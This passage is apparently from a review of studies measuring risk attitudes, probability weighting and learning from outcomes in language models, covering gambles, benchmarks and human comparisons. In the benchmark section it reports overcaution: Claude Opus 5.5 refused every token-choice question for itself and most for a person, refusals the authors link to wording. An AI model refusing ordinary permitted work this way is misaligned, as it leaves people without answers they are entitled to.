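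Gamble R shows why. Suppose we learn from an agent's actions that it values R at 32.6. It might value the 27 at 27 and the 57 at 83, or the 57 at 57 and the 27 at 29.9. Both pairs fit, since 0.1 × 83 + 0.9 × 27 and 0.1 × 57 + 0.9 × 29.9 each come to about 32.6. If the chance of 57 rises to 50%, the first pair gives the gamble a value of 55 and the second about 43. An experimenter can find out which pair is right by offering each payoff on its own, but someone watching a deployed agent usually can't.

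Skalse and Abate also ask what happens if the assumed planner is wrong. The logistic model still recovers the full ranking if its noise scale is wrong, but they prove that it offers no such guarantee under any other error, including unmodelled coin flips and probability weighting. If the aim is only to find the best course of action, it is enough that the true agent chooses the best action most often. Even without a guarantee, a small error doesn't necessarily ruin the estimate. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which estimation errors shrank as the assumed planner became more realistic.

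Most of this research assumes that agents are risk-neutral. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) instead separates the reward for a task from a utility function over the total reward. A risk-averse agent's choices can therefore depend on what it has already earned. In the paper's example, someone who already has €1,000 might gamble for a further €150, while someone with nothing takes a sure €50.

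Many utility functions usually fit the same behaviour, even when the observer knows the reward function exactly. If every action has a certain outcome, the behaviour reveals nothing about risk attitude. A coding agent's thousands of routine edits are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a small chance of destroying a database. Observing the agent in several environments with different odds narrows the possibilities, which is also why experimenters have to vary the probabilities.

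### Instructions and recognised tests

An AI agent's choices may also express someone else's preference, as when a trading agent buys little-known shares because its customer asked for them. Buchanan and Foster note that prompted behaviour lasts only while the prompt is present, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In their main experiment, they do not tell the model how to make the trade-off, and they call what they measure a default preference.

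No prompt is completely neutral. One study's prompt, for example, asks about an "annual financial portfolio", which may itself encourage caution. An experimenter can separate a system's default risk preference from the effect of its instructions by offering the same gambles under several instructions, including one to maximise expected value and one that doesn't mention risk. This is harder for observers of a commercial agent because the operator's instructions may be hidden.

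A language model's training data may also include the tests themselves, since Allais's choices and the Holt–Laury list appear in many papers and textbooks. The model can then reproduce the usual human answer, or the answer given as rational in textbooks, without weighing the payoffs. To reduce this risk, Ge and colleagues designed gambles similar to the classic ones but with different details.

Even with new numbers, two options with neatly stated prizes and probabilities look like an experiment or an exam question. A model might calculate the expected values because that is the standard way to answer such a question, then act quite differently when the same odds arise during a coding task. Researchers could test this by putting the same gamble in both settings. If the choice changes, the questionnaire answers are a poor guide to the agent's behaviour at work, however precisely researchers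 estimate the parameters from them.

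## What language models choose when the odds are stated

The most direct way to test how a language model chooses between skewed gambles is to state the payoffs and probabilities and ask it to choose. The experimenter then doesn't have to guess which odds the model is using, provided it uses the stated ones. To detect overweighting of small probabilities, at least one option must offer a small chance of a prize large enough to compete with the safer alternative. Several published experiments don't include such an option.

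### Three models from 2024

In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro on three lists of choices based on an earlier study of Vietnamese villagers. In the first list, the safer option has a 30% chance of paying 20 and otherwise pays 5. The riskier option has a 90% chance of paying 2 and a 10% chance of paying a prize that grows from 34 in the first row to 850 in the fourteenth. Those odds make the riskier option exactly as skewed as R, so the list can show whether a model overweights a 10% chance. The second list uses more likely prizes, and the third mixes gains and losses at even odds. Each model went through all three lists 300 times.

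The researchers assumed a utility function x^(1−σ) for gains, where a positive σ means concave utility, and a weighting function with a single parameter α:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

As with γ in the 1992 function, a model overweights small probabilities when α is below 1 and underweights them when α is above 1. The table gives the average estimates and the certainty equivalents they imply for three gambles from earlier sections.

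| Model | σ | α | Weight on a 10% chance | R | L | 1% chance of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 1.18 | 6.9% | 28.6 | 29.7 | below 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 0.76 | 15.2% | 31.1 | 26.8 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 12.5% | 30.2 | 27.3 | 0.5 |

Jia and colleagues call all three models risk-averse because σ is positive. But the estimates for Claude and Gemini imply that they would take R over a sure 30, which an agent that is risk-averse in the strict sense would never do. ChatGPT-4-Turbo would refuse R and prefer L to R, because it gives too little weight to both R's rare prize and L's rare loss.

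The last column is an extrapolation, because the lists contain no probability below 10%. It shows that a model can overweight small chances and still place little value on a long shot. The estimates for Gemini give a 1% chance a weight of 2.2%, but its utility function is so concave that a prize of 1,000 has only about 33 times the utility of a prize of 1.

These estimates rest on very little information per run, because the model gave only the last row in which it would take the safer option, not a choice for every row. For the first two lists, it could answer from 1 to 13. An agent that ignored the payoffs and answered 7 both times would get a σ of about 0.37 and an α of about 0.70. The human averages that Jia and colleagues cite are 0.48 and 0.69, so a habit of picking the middle row could be mistaken for ordinary human probability weighting.

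The reported spread of Claude's α is also wrong. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.26, but the values run from 0.555 to 0.81, so it can be at most 0.13.

The direction of the weighting, which depends on whether α is above or below 1, also changed with the prompt. When the researchers asked the models to imagine a person with a randomly assigned age, sex, education, marital status and home area, ChatGPT-4-Turbo's α fell from 1.18 to 0.85, while Gemini's rose from 0.88 to 1.22.

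### A betting task that seems to show neglect of small chances

Li, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) that language models treat unlikely events as even less likely than they are. They gave the Cambridge Gambling Task to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and 120 people. In each round, the player sees ten boxes in two colours and knows that one box hides a coin. The player picks a colour and stakes between 5% and 95% of their points on it. The split ranges from six boxes against four to nine against one, and a winning bet earns as many points as the player staked, whichever colour they picked.

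Leaving out a term for colour bias, the fitted model turns a proportion r of red boxes into the probability

r^α / (r^α + (1 − r)^α)

Here a higher α pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. At α = 5, a 10% chance becomes about 0.002%. The five language models had average α values of 4.3 to 5.0, compared with 2.9 for the people.

That figure has almost no bearing on long shots because the task doesn't offer any. With nine red boxes and one blue box, a bet on blue has a 10% chance of doubling the stake and a bet on red has a 90% chance. Anyone who wants more points should bet on red, however strongly they overweight small chances. The weighting agent with γ = 0.61 gives the two chances weights of 18.6% and 71.2%, so it picks red too. A test of overweighting would have to award many more points for a win on blue than for a win on red.

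The functional form is also a problem, because it uses the same number for how likely the player is to pick red and for how heavily the player weights a win on red. Under this form, an agent that doesn't distort probabilities (α = 1) would pick red only 60% of the time when six of the ten boxes are red. The language models picked the majority colour nearly every time at every ratio, and the fit could reproduce that only with a very high α. Even the highest value the researchers allowed, 5, predicts that a player will pick the majority colour only 88% of the time when the split is six to four. The estimates therefore mainly show that the models were consistent, and they don't contradict the overweighting that Jia and colleagues found in Claude and Gemini.

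People staked little when the odds were weak and more as the odds improved, but the language models adjusted their bets much less. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds, Claude more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than half and Gemini usually less than 30%.

Li and colleagues treat staking the maximum, 95%, as the strategy that maximises expected utility, which is true if utility means points. Over several rounds, though, this strategy is a long shot. The player starts with 100 points and plays eight rounds before the points reset. If each of the eight possible ratios comes up once, a player who always stakes 95% on the likelier colour has a 9% chance of winning every round and finishing with about 20,900 points. That outcome accounts for 93% of the expected final score of roughly 2,060. The player has a 64% chance of losing at least twice and finishing with about 14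 points or fewer.

O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close to playing this way. They may have accepted a small chance of a huge score, or they may have treated each round on its own and ignored how the losses compound. The data don't show which, but a model that maximises expected value one round at a time can end up with a very skewed gamble.

### Models that prospect theory doesn't fit

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* used the same lists as Jia and colleagues, but with payoffs about twice as large, so the 10% prize reached 1,700. It presented the 35 choices one at a time in random order, so that models could not default to a middle row, and asked each model each question 256 times. It fitted the answers using the 1992 weighting function.

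| Model | γ | Weight on a 10% chance | Average prediction error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.58 | 19.1% | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 15.6% | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 14.1% | 0.134 | 0.225 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.87 | 12.9% | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.90 | 12.2% | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.89 | 0.14% | 0.115 | 0.206 |
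| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.65 | 0.03% | 0.047 | 0.116 |

The prediction error is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of choices for the safer option. The pseudo-R² compares the fit with random guessing, which scores zero. A fit counts as acceptable in the study if the error is at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. Llama and Qwen2.5-14B fail both tests, so their weighting parameters are a poor description of how they choose.

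An estimate can pass the tests and still not be believable. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest error, but its fit probably looks accurate because its answers were close to chance. A model whose answers always split 70:30 would get a pseudo-R² of only 0.12 even if the theory predicted that split perfectly. GPT-5 Mini's estimates predict that it would usually turn down a 10% chance of 1,700, an option with an expected value of about 175, for one with an expected value of 19. That would be extreme neglect of small chances, so it is worth checking the model's actual answers in that row before drawing conclusions from γ.

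The choice rule also has no free parameter for noise. Under this rule, an agent with linear utility picks the better option more than 99% of the time when the expected values differ by 5. If a risk-neutral model makes more mistakes than that, the fit can account for them only by curving the utility function, which shrinks the differences in utility between options. The estimated exponents of 0.43 to 0.60 may therefore partly reflect inconsistency and overstate risk aversion.

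The instructions also limit how far the results apply. The open models had to answer without reasoning, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini could reason but were told not to calculate expected values. Economists often want quick, intuitive answers from people, but someone who uses an agent to trade shares will probably let it do arithmetic.

A further test replaced the percentages with phrases such as "very unlikely". The researchers first estimated the probability that each of the five open models seemed to attach to each phrase. When both options used phrases, Qwen2.5-14B's γ rose from 0.90 to 1.74, which would mean that it switched from overweighting small chances to underweighting them. But some phrases were poor substitutes for the percentages. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model treated it as 46%. After the researchers rescaled the two chances to add up to one,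 the chance meant to be 10% was about 32%, so the gamble was no longer a long shot.

### Does weighting reflect an attitude to risk?

Even a clear case of overweighting might have nothing to do with risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, the economist Ryan Oprea (2024) compared how people value lotteries with how they value riskless "mirrors". The lottery R pays the contents of one box drawn at random from a hundred, of which ten contain 57 and ninety contain 27. Its mirror always pays the average of all hundred boxes, which is 30.

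A mirror involves no chance, so neither curved utility nor probability weighting gives a reason to value it at anything but 30. Yet Oprea's subjects tended to overvalue mirrors with a few high-value boxes and undervalue those with many, much as they did with the corresponding lotteries. He concluded that the usual weighting pattern comes largely from the difficulty of combining payoffs and probabilities. But the comparison depends on subjects understanding the mirror, since anyone who mistakes it for a lottery will price it as one.

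Before Oprea's study appeared, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) used language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. According to *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, they found prospect-theory patterns mainly when the prompt gave the model a persona, such as someone who is bad at maths. Without a persona, capable models tended to compute the expected value. This fits Oprea's account, since the pattern appears when the model acts as though it can't do the calculation. But the model may also be imitating people who are bad at maths by reproducing the answers they give in its training data.

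Mirrors would be a useful control for any model that seems to prefer long shots. If a model values R at 32.6 and R's mirror at 30, its preference for R is at least partly a response to chance. If it values both at 32.6, it is probably combining the numbers badly, and better arithmetic should remove the bias.

### The movement towards expected value

Newer models appear to calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 on a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. The gamble had a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens, an invented currency, and otherwise paid nothing. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. Each model made the choice 50 times for each of the eleven sure amounts, and the researchers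 repeated the test with different answer formats, orders and layouts, and with and without written reasoning.

Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10, but a risk-neutral model can easily score 9.5. It gambles when the sure amount is 9, and if it takes the sure amount at 10, where the two options are tied, the fitted curve crosses one half between 9 and 10. The smaller models changed less steadily. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking at 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano was clearly risk-averse at 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of risk neutrality.

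A tendency to compute expected values would explain why newer models also give steadier answers, because a calculation gives the same result regardless of the question's wording. The older GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together and when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing. This supports the explanation, because both conditions make the calculation easier.

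Older models often stated the correct expected value but chose against it. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and examined 13,538 answers in which a model had rejected the option with the higher expected value. In most families, at least 93% of these answers stated an expected value, and it was rarely wrong. The older models more often based their choice on some feature of the scenario instead. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The newer model departed from expected value less often in every family except GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

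Some studies find that models become less human-like as they improve, but *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin, 2026) reports that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences. The difference may be due to the tasks. A coin toss for 20 tokens is close to an expected-value exercise, while other preference tasks may resemble questions with a well-known human answer.

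Marks and Vollberg offered models the 50:50 gambles described in the first section and also asked them to rate how outcomes would feel. The ratings diverged from the choices, so asking a model how bad a loss would feel is a poor substitute for offering it the gamble.

### Higher stakes bring back risk aversion

GPT-5.6 Sol became risk-averse as the stakes rose. In another part of the Rethink Priorities benchmark, each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the expected value. Over the same range, the certainty equivalents of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from about 5% below the expected value to 15% below, and Claude Sonnet 5's went from 10% below to 24% below. Those of two older or smaller open models, Llama 4 Maverick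 and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of the expected value at all stakes.

A log-utility agent with no other wealth would give up 13% of the expected value at every stake. One with about $6 million in other wealth would give up 8% at the highest stake and almost nothing at the lowest, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, although the model has no such wealth. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the frontier models may be reproducing how people respond to higher stakes, or that training has made them more careful when a decision matters more. Either way, they conclude that the token results alone do not show that these models always maximise expected value.

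Long shots usually offer large prizes, so a model that refuses a 1% chance of $10 million may be reacting to the size of the sum as much as to the odds. An experimenter can separate the two effects by offering the same prize at different probabilities.

### The exceptions among Claude models

Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception to the trend towards a single rule. In the token game, its certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself, 9.48 when it chose for another AI system and 7.98 when it chose for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 had certainty equivalents of about 9.5 in all three cases. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, distinguished between itself and a person even more than Opus 5 did, with 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person.

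The researchers then told the models that the tokens would determine a reward: money for a person, or extra processors or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour for an AI system. Of the 20 statistically reliable changes in the models' choices that followed, 18 were towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to the stakes. Nobody delivered the rewards, and it is unclear whether the models treated them as real.

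Opus 5 was also less stable than the other leading models. The benchmark measures stability by how far a model's certainty equivalent varies, so a higher number means a less stable model. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.31 tokens for Opus 5, compared with 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 and 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens and had no effect on the other three. (One passage of the paper describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable", which reads these numbers the wrong way round.)

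The gap was wider in the benchmark's thirteen realistic scenarios, which covered subjects such as medicine, farming and an AI system's access to computing power, all with even odds. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. Most other models stayed close to expected value, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, like Opus 5, avoided risk when they managed a teachers' pension fund. They had to choose between a certain annual return and a fund that would return either 12% or 2%.

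Opus 5's explanation was that, although the gamble had the higher expected return, a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. This amounts to describing concave utility. It is uncertain whether this reasoning led to the choice, because models' explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable.

Another scenario shows why refusing a gamble isn't always risk aversion. Opus 5 could either be allowed to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. It chose the 14, although the gamble's average was 45, and explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. A risk-neutral agent that preferred less autonomy would make the same choice. The benchmark records a large risk premium here only because its scoring treats more autonomy as better.

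The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question in which it had to choose tokens for itself and 69% of those in which it chose for a person. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. When the model refuses, it hasn't chosen the sure amount, so we can't infer a certainty equivalent. Mikaelson and colleagues nevertheless describe the refusals as more extreme risk aversion and worry that the newest models are moving towards extremes. They also suspect that the wording triggered the refusals, and the effect of the order supports this.

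### Why even odds leave long shots untested

All the gambles in the benchmark have zero skewness. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and note that choices with a very small chance of an extreme payoff or backfire are particularly important for safety. They say their method could cover such gambles.

GPT-4.1's choices in the even-odds gamble over 20 tokens don't indicate which of the two agents in the previous section it resembles. Its 7.57 almost matches both, but the agent that overweights small probabilities values a 1% chance of 1,000 at 37, while the one with the more concave utility function values it at 1.4.

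GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably calculate the expected value here too. If so, it would be indifferent among R, S and L, and would choose a one-in-a-million chance of 11 million tokens over a sure 10. It would also take the coding shortcut from the first section, which saves time on average despite a 0.5% chance of destroying data. Relying more on expected value doesn't necessarily make an agent more cautious about rare disasters.

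The benchmark suggests that models might choose differently when a low payoff has an explicit consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. In scenarios like these, their choices were risk-averse and hardly changed when the researchers reworded the prompt. The researchers think, tentatively, that some models treat the threshold for such a consequence as a line they must not cross. A coding agent that treated data loss this way would reject the shortcut even if the chance of losing the data were far below 0.5%. But the bad outcome had a 50% chance in these scenarios, so they don't show whether models would make the same choice when it is rare.

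Two questions would largely settle how a model treats a 1% chance. Each offers a choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of a prize, which is 900 in the first question and 1,100 in the second. An expected-value maximiser takes the sure 10 in the first and the gamble in the second. The overweighting agent takes both gambles, which it values at about 33 and 41, and the agent with the more concave utility function refuses both. Jia and colleagues and *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* used 10% chances, which are a less sensitive test because the 1992 function inflates a 10% chance by a much smaller factor than a 1% chance.

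## When the agent must learn the odds from outcomes

A trading agent is seldom told that a large gain has a 1% chance of occurring. It has to estimate how often large gains occur from past prices or its own past results. According to *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, people overweight a rare event when they are told its probability, but underweight it when they choose from experience. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

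An agent that passes up a long shot after seeing the gamble's past outcomes may not dislike long shots. Those outcomes may not include a win. The agent may also give most weight to recent outcomes, have stopped choosing the gamble after a bad start, or favour whichever option pays more most of the time.

### Prizes that never appear in the record

Suppose an agent sees 20 past outcomes of a gamble that pays 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The chance that none of them is a win is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. (If the probability of winning were 5%, it would be 36%.) An agent that trusts a record with no wins will value the gamble at zero. In the other 18% of cases, the record contains at least one win, so the agent estimates the probability of winning at 5% or more and values the gamble at 50 or more.

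These estimates average 10, the gamble's expected value. But a risk-neutral agent that relied on them would choose a sure 10 over the long shot about 82% of the time. An observer who compared its choices with the true odds would conclude that it underweights small chances.

The same error slightly favours L over R. If a risk-neutral agent sees 20 independent outcomes of each and picks the one with the higher average, it picks L 42% of the time and R 37%, and the averages tie otherwise. Longer records reduce the problem slowly, and a prize with a 1% chance is still missing from 37% of records with 100 outcomes.

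Missing prizes can't fully explain the human pattern, because *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports a description–experience gap even at 50:50 odds, where neither outcome is rare. But how well people learn the odds does seem to matter. In an exploratory analysis, *The Experience-Experience Gap* reports that people learning about treasure chests in one task favoured those with positively skewed payoffs. In a bandit task, where people choose repeatedly and learn from the payoffs, their choices favoured negatively skewed chests. The paper attributes the difference to how completely each task lets people learn the distribution.

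### Giving too much weight to recent outcomes

An agent with a long record of outcomes can still base its estimates on only the most recent ones. Models of learning usually represent this with a learning rate α. After each payoff, the agent moves its estimate of the option's value towards that payoff by a fraction α of the gap between them. If α is 1, the estimate equals the last payoff. If α is 0.3, the estimate is about as noisy as an average of six outcomes, however many the agent has seen.

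If an agent with α = 0.3 sees every outcome of the 1% long shot, its estimate is close to zero after a long run without a win. A win raises the estimate to about 300, and each later loss reduces it by 30%. The agent therefore prefers the long shot to a sure 10 for about ten rounds after a win and refuses it the rest of the time, which is most rounds because wins are rare.

We can detect this habit by reordering the record of outcomes. Moving a win from the start of the record to the end changes this agent's choice, but does not affect an agent that averages all the outcomes.

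### Giving up after a bad start

Denrell and March named the hot-stove effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains that the effect can make even a risk-neutral agent avoid risk. The agent stops choosing an option that has turned out badly, so it gets no further outcomes that could correct its estimate.

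Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between R and a sure 29, and sees only the payoff of the option it picks. It tries R once, then always takes the option with the higher average payoff so far. There is a 90% chance that its first try of R pays 27, in which case it takes the sure 29 from then on and never sees the 57.

L usually starts well because it has a 90% chance of paying 33, but the agent abandons it if the 3 turns up within the first seven plays, which happens 52% of the time. Since both gambles are worth 30 on average, abandoning either one is a mistake. The agent seems to neglect R's rare gain and exaggerate L's rare loss. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* likewise notes that the hot-stove effect can make people act as if they overweight a rare disaster, although people usually underweight rare events when they decide from experience.

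In simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, harmful risk aversion became prominent when agents had a high learning rate, or when they explored little and nearly always chose the option they currently rated higher.

Showing the agent what the other option would have paid removes the hot-stove effect, because the agent keeps learning about an option it has stopped choosing. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* used this to test how people adapt to change. When people saw only their own payoffs, they chose the better option 44% of the time if the change was an improvement and 67% if it was a deterioration. When they saw both payoffs, the figures were 52% and 64%. The gap fell from 23 percentage points to 12, so the hot-stove effect was not the only cause.

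### Favouring the option that usually pays more

When an agent sees independent outcomes of R and L side by side, L pays more in 81% of the pairs, because the probability that L pays 33 and R pays 27 is 0.9 × 0.9. L wins these pairs by only 6, while R wins the others by 24 or 54, so their average payoffs are equal. An agent that counts wins and ignores their size will choose L. This looks like an aversion to positive skewness, but the agent would choose any option that wins this often.

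People seem to do something similar. *Skewness Preference and Frequent Winners in Decisions from Experience*, by Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens, reports seven studies of people who learned about options from outcomes. People appeared to prefer left-skewed options because those options won most direct comparisons, which the researchers call the frequent-winner effect. By changing which option won more often, the researchers could make people favour either the right-skewed or the left-skewed option.

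The researchers could produce a preference between two options with identical distributions by arranging the outcomes so that one paid more in 20 of 30 pairs, a result that differences in payoffs or probabilities can't explain. When neither option had the higher payoff more often, people tended to choose the right-skewed one, which the researchers interpret as an intrinsic preference for positive skewness.

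*The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions* (Vanunu and Newell, 2025) disputes that interpretation. In the study with balanced wins, participants saw 30 pairs of dividends from two stocks. Vanunu and Newell suggest that people remember mainly the pairs with the largest differences. If a participant recalled nine or fewer of those pairs, the right-skewed stock would have paid more in most of them, so selective memory could explain a preference for it.

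Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens (2025), in *Reply to Vanunu and Newell*, answer that this kind of memory would also make people choose the right-skewed option when the left-skewed one wins more often, but people did the opposite. The frequent-winner effect therefore has stronger support than the preference people show when neither option wins more often. Olschewski and colleagues call for more work on how stable skewness effects are in that case.

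In *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, people judged how satisfying a series of payments was instead of choosing between gambles. They found negatively skewed payments more satisfying, and model fits suggest that this holds for about 90% of participants. A worker paid according to L would usually receive its higher amount, while R would usually pay its lower one.

Win counts also depend on which outcomes of the two options occur together. In the example from the discussion of salience, option A pays 46 with probability 36% and otherwise 21, and option B pays 39 with probability 64% and otherwise 14. A pays more than B on 72 of the 100 balls in the first arrangement, but on only 36 in the second. An agent that counts wins therefore chooses A in the first and B in the second, the reverse of what salience theory predicts.

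### Language models that follow the last outcome

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people on four tasks. Each person or model agent did one task, choosing between options A and B 100 times without being told the odds. After every choice, they saw the outcomes of both options, which rules out the hot-stove effect.

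In the first two tasks, A always paid zero:

- Task 1: B paid 1 with probability 90% and −10 otherwise, an average of −0.1.
- Task 2: B paid −1 with probability 90% and 10 otherwise, an average of +0.1.
- Task 3: A paid 6 or 0 at even odds, and B paid 8 when A paid 6 and 0 when A paid 0.
- Task 4: A paid 6 or 0 at even odds, and B paid 9 when A paid 0 and 0 when A paid 6.

B has the same skewness as L in Task 1 and as R in Task 2. The models played in a chat format, where earlier rounds were part of the conversation, and a list format, where each new prompt also listed every earlier choice with both payoffs. The table shows how often each group chose B.

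| Group | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini, list | 90% | 33% | 77% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% | 67% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, list | 74% | 16% | 96% | 61% |
| People | 71% | 28% | 91% | 65% |

In Tasks 1 and 2, both the people and the models acted as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. Sampling error alone would not produce this pattern. In Task 1, an agent that always picked the option with the higher average so far would have a 39% chance of choosing B after 20 rounds and a 45% chance after 100, both well below the rates in the table.

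The models' choices after a rare outcome suggest that they relied on recent payoffs rather than a count of wins. Counting wins could explain the totals, since the option that looks better without the rare outcome pays more in 90% of rounds. But when B lost 10 in Task 1, the models rarely chose it in the next round and had almost entirely returned to it by the round after that, even though one loss would barely change a count of wins. Task 4 gives similar evidence. Both options win equally often there, so counting wins would favor neither, yet in the chat format both models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round 100% of the time.

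People were least sensitive to a rare outcome three rounds after it occurred, then gradually became more sensitive, as if they expected it to return. They also tended to switch after a surprise, even a pleasant one. In Task 2, people who had just won 10 with B switched away from it 67% of the time, compared with 48% after losing 1 with it. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people look for patterns in the sequence. The models showed neither effect.

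GPT-4o mini doesn't quite fit the recency account in Task 2. In the chat format, its choices matched the previous round's better option only 56% of the time. A rule of repeating any choice that paid more than zero, and otherwise switching, matched 92% of them. Because A never pays more than zero and B seldom does, this rule mostly alternates between the two. The model's 49% is therefore not a sign that it weighed the rare prize more sensibly than Gemini did.

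Both models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, so they had no room to calculate. The recency effect persisted even in the list format, where the prompt contained all the numbers needed for an average.

### Models that reason and models that converse

Ge and colleagues included models that reason before answering. They compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles, each paying nothing if the prize doesn't come up:

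| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with 33% | 96 with 34% | 33 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 5,000 with 80% | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 with 10% | 4 with 20% | 0.7 and 0.8 |

They also turned every pair into losses. They either stated the odds or gave a history of 20 or 100 randomly generated payoffs for each option. The models read these histories rather than choosing which option to sample, so the hot-stove effect could not arise here either. Including variations in option order and requests for explanations, each model got 324 questions, ten times each.

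Across all the questions, the choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the payoffs were gains or losses. The correlation for humans was only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose pairs of options on which people tend to depart from expected value.

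When models saw histories of payoffs instead of stated odds, the choices of every leading model moved away from expected value. The change was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. People's choices moved closer to expected value. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the text was probably not the problem. Smaller open reasoning models had more trouble with histories than the leading ones did.

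Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, but its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. The researchers also tested intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 models. They found no systematic effect of the later training stages, which use preferences and reinforcement learning, and suspect that the difference begins earlier, when developers train the model on example answers.

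These comparisons don't show whether mathematical skill itself matters or whether the trained models just calculate more before answering. Conversational models were often further from expected value when asked for a brief mathematical explanation than when asked for one sentence of any kind.

### What the weighting estimates can't show

Ge and colleagues' prospect-theory estimates use the 1992 weighting function, so a γ below 1 again means that an agent overweights small chances.

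| Agent | γ with stated odds | γ with histories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The choices don't support a literal reading of the estimates. On that reading, the reasoning models treat a stated 10% chance as about 14% but correctly weight a 10% chance they learn from a history. An agent with utility x^0.87 and γ = 0.81, which overweights small chances, chooses A in the first two pairs and B in the third. So do an agent with utility x^1.33 and γ = 1.16, which underweights them, and an expected-value maximiser, which doesn't distort probabilities. If a model always makes these choices, the data can't show whether it distorts probabilities or in which direction.

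For example, GPT-5.1's estimated γ with stated odds is 0.81, which is outside the 95% confidence interval the researchers report (1.14 to 1.22). Another version of their model, fitted to the same answers, gives 1.16. The researchers warn against treating the parameters as precise.

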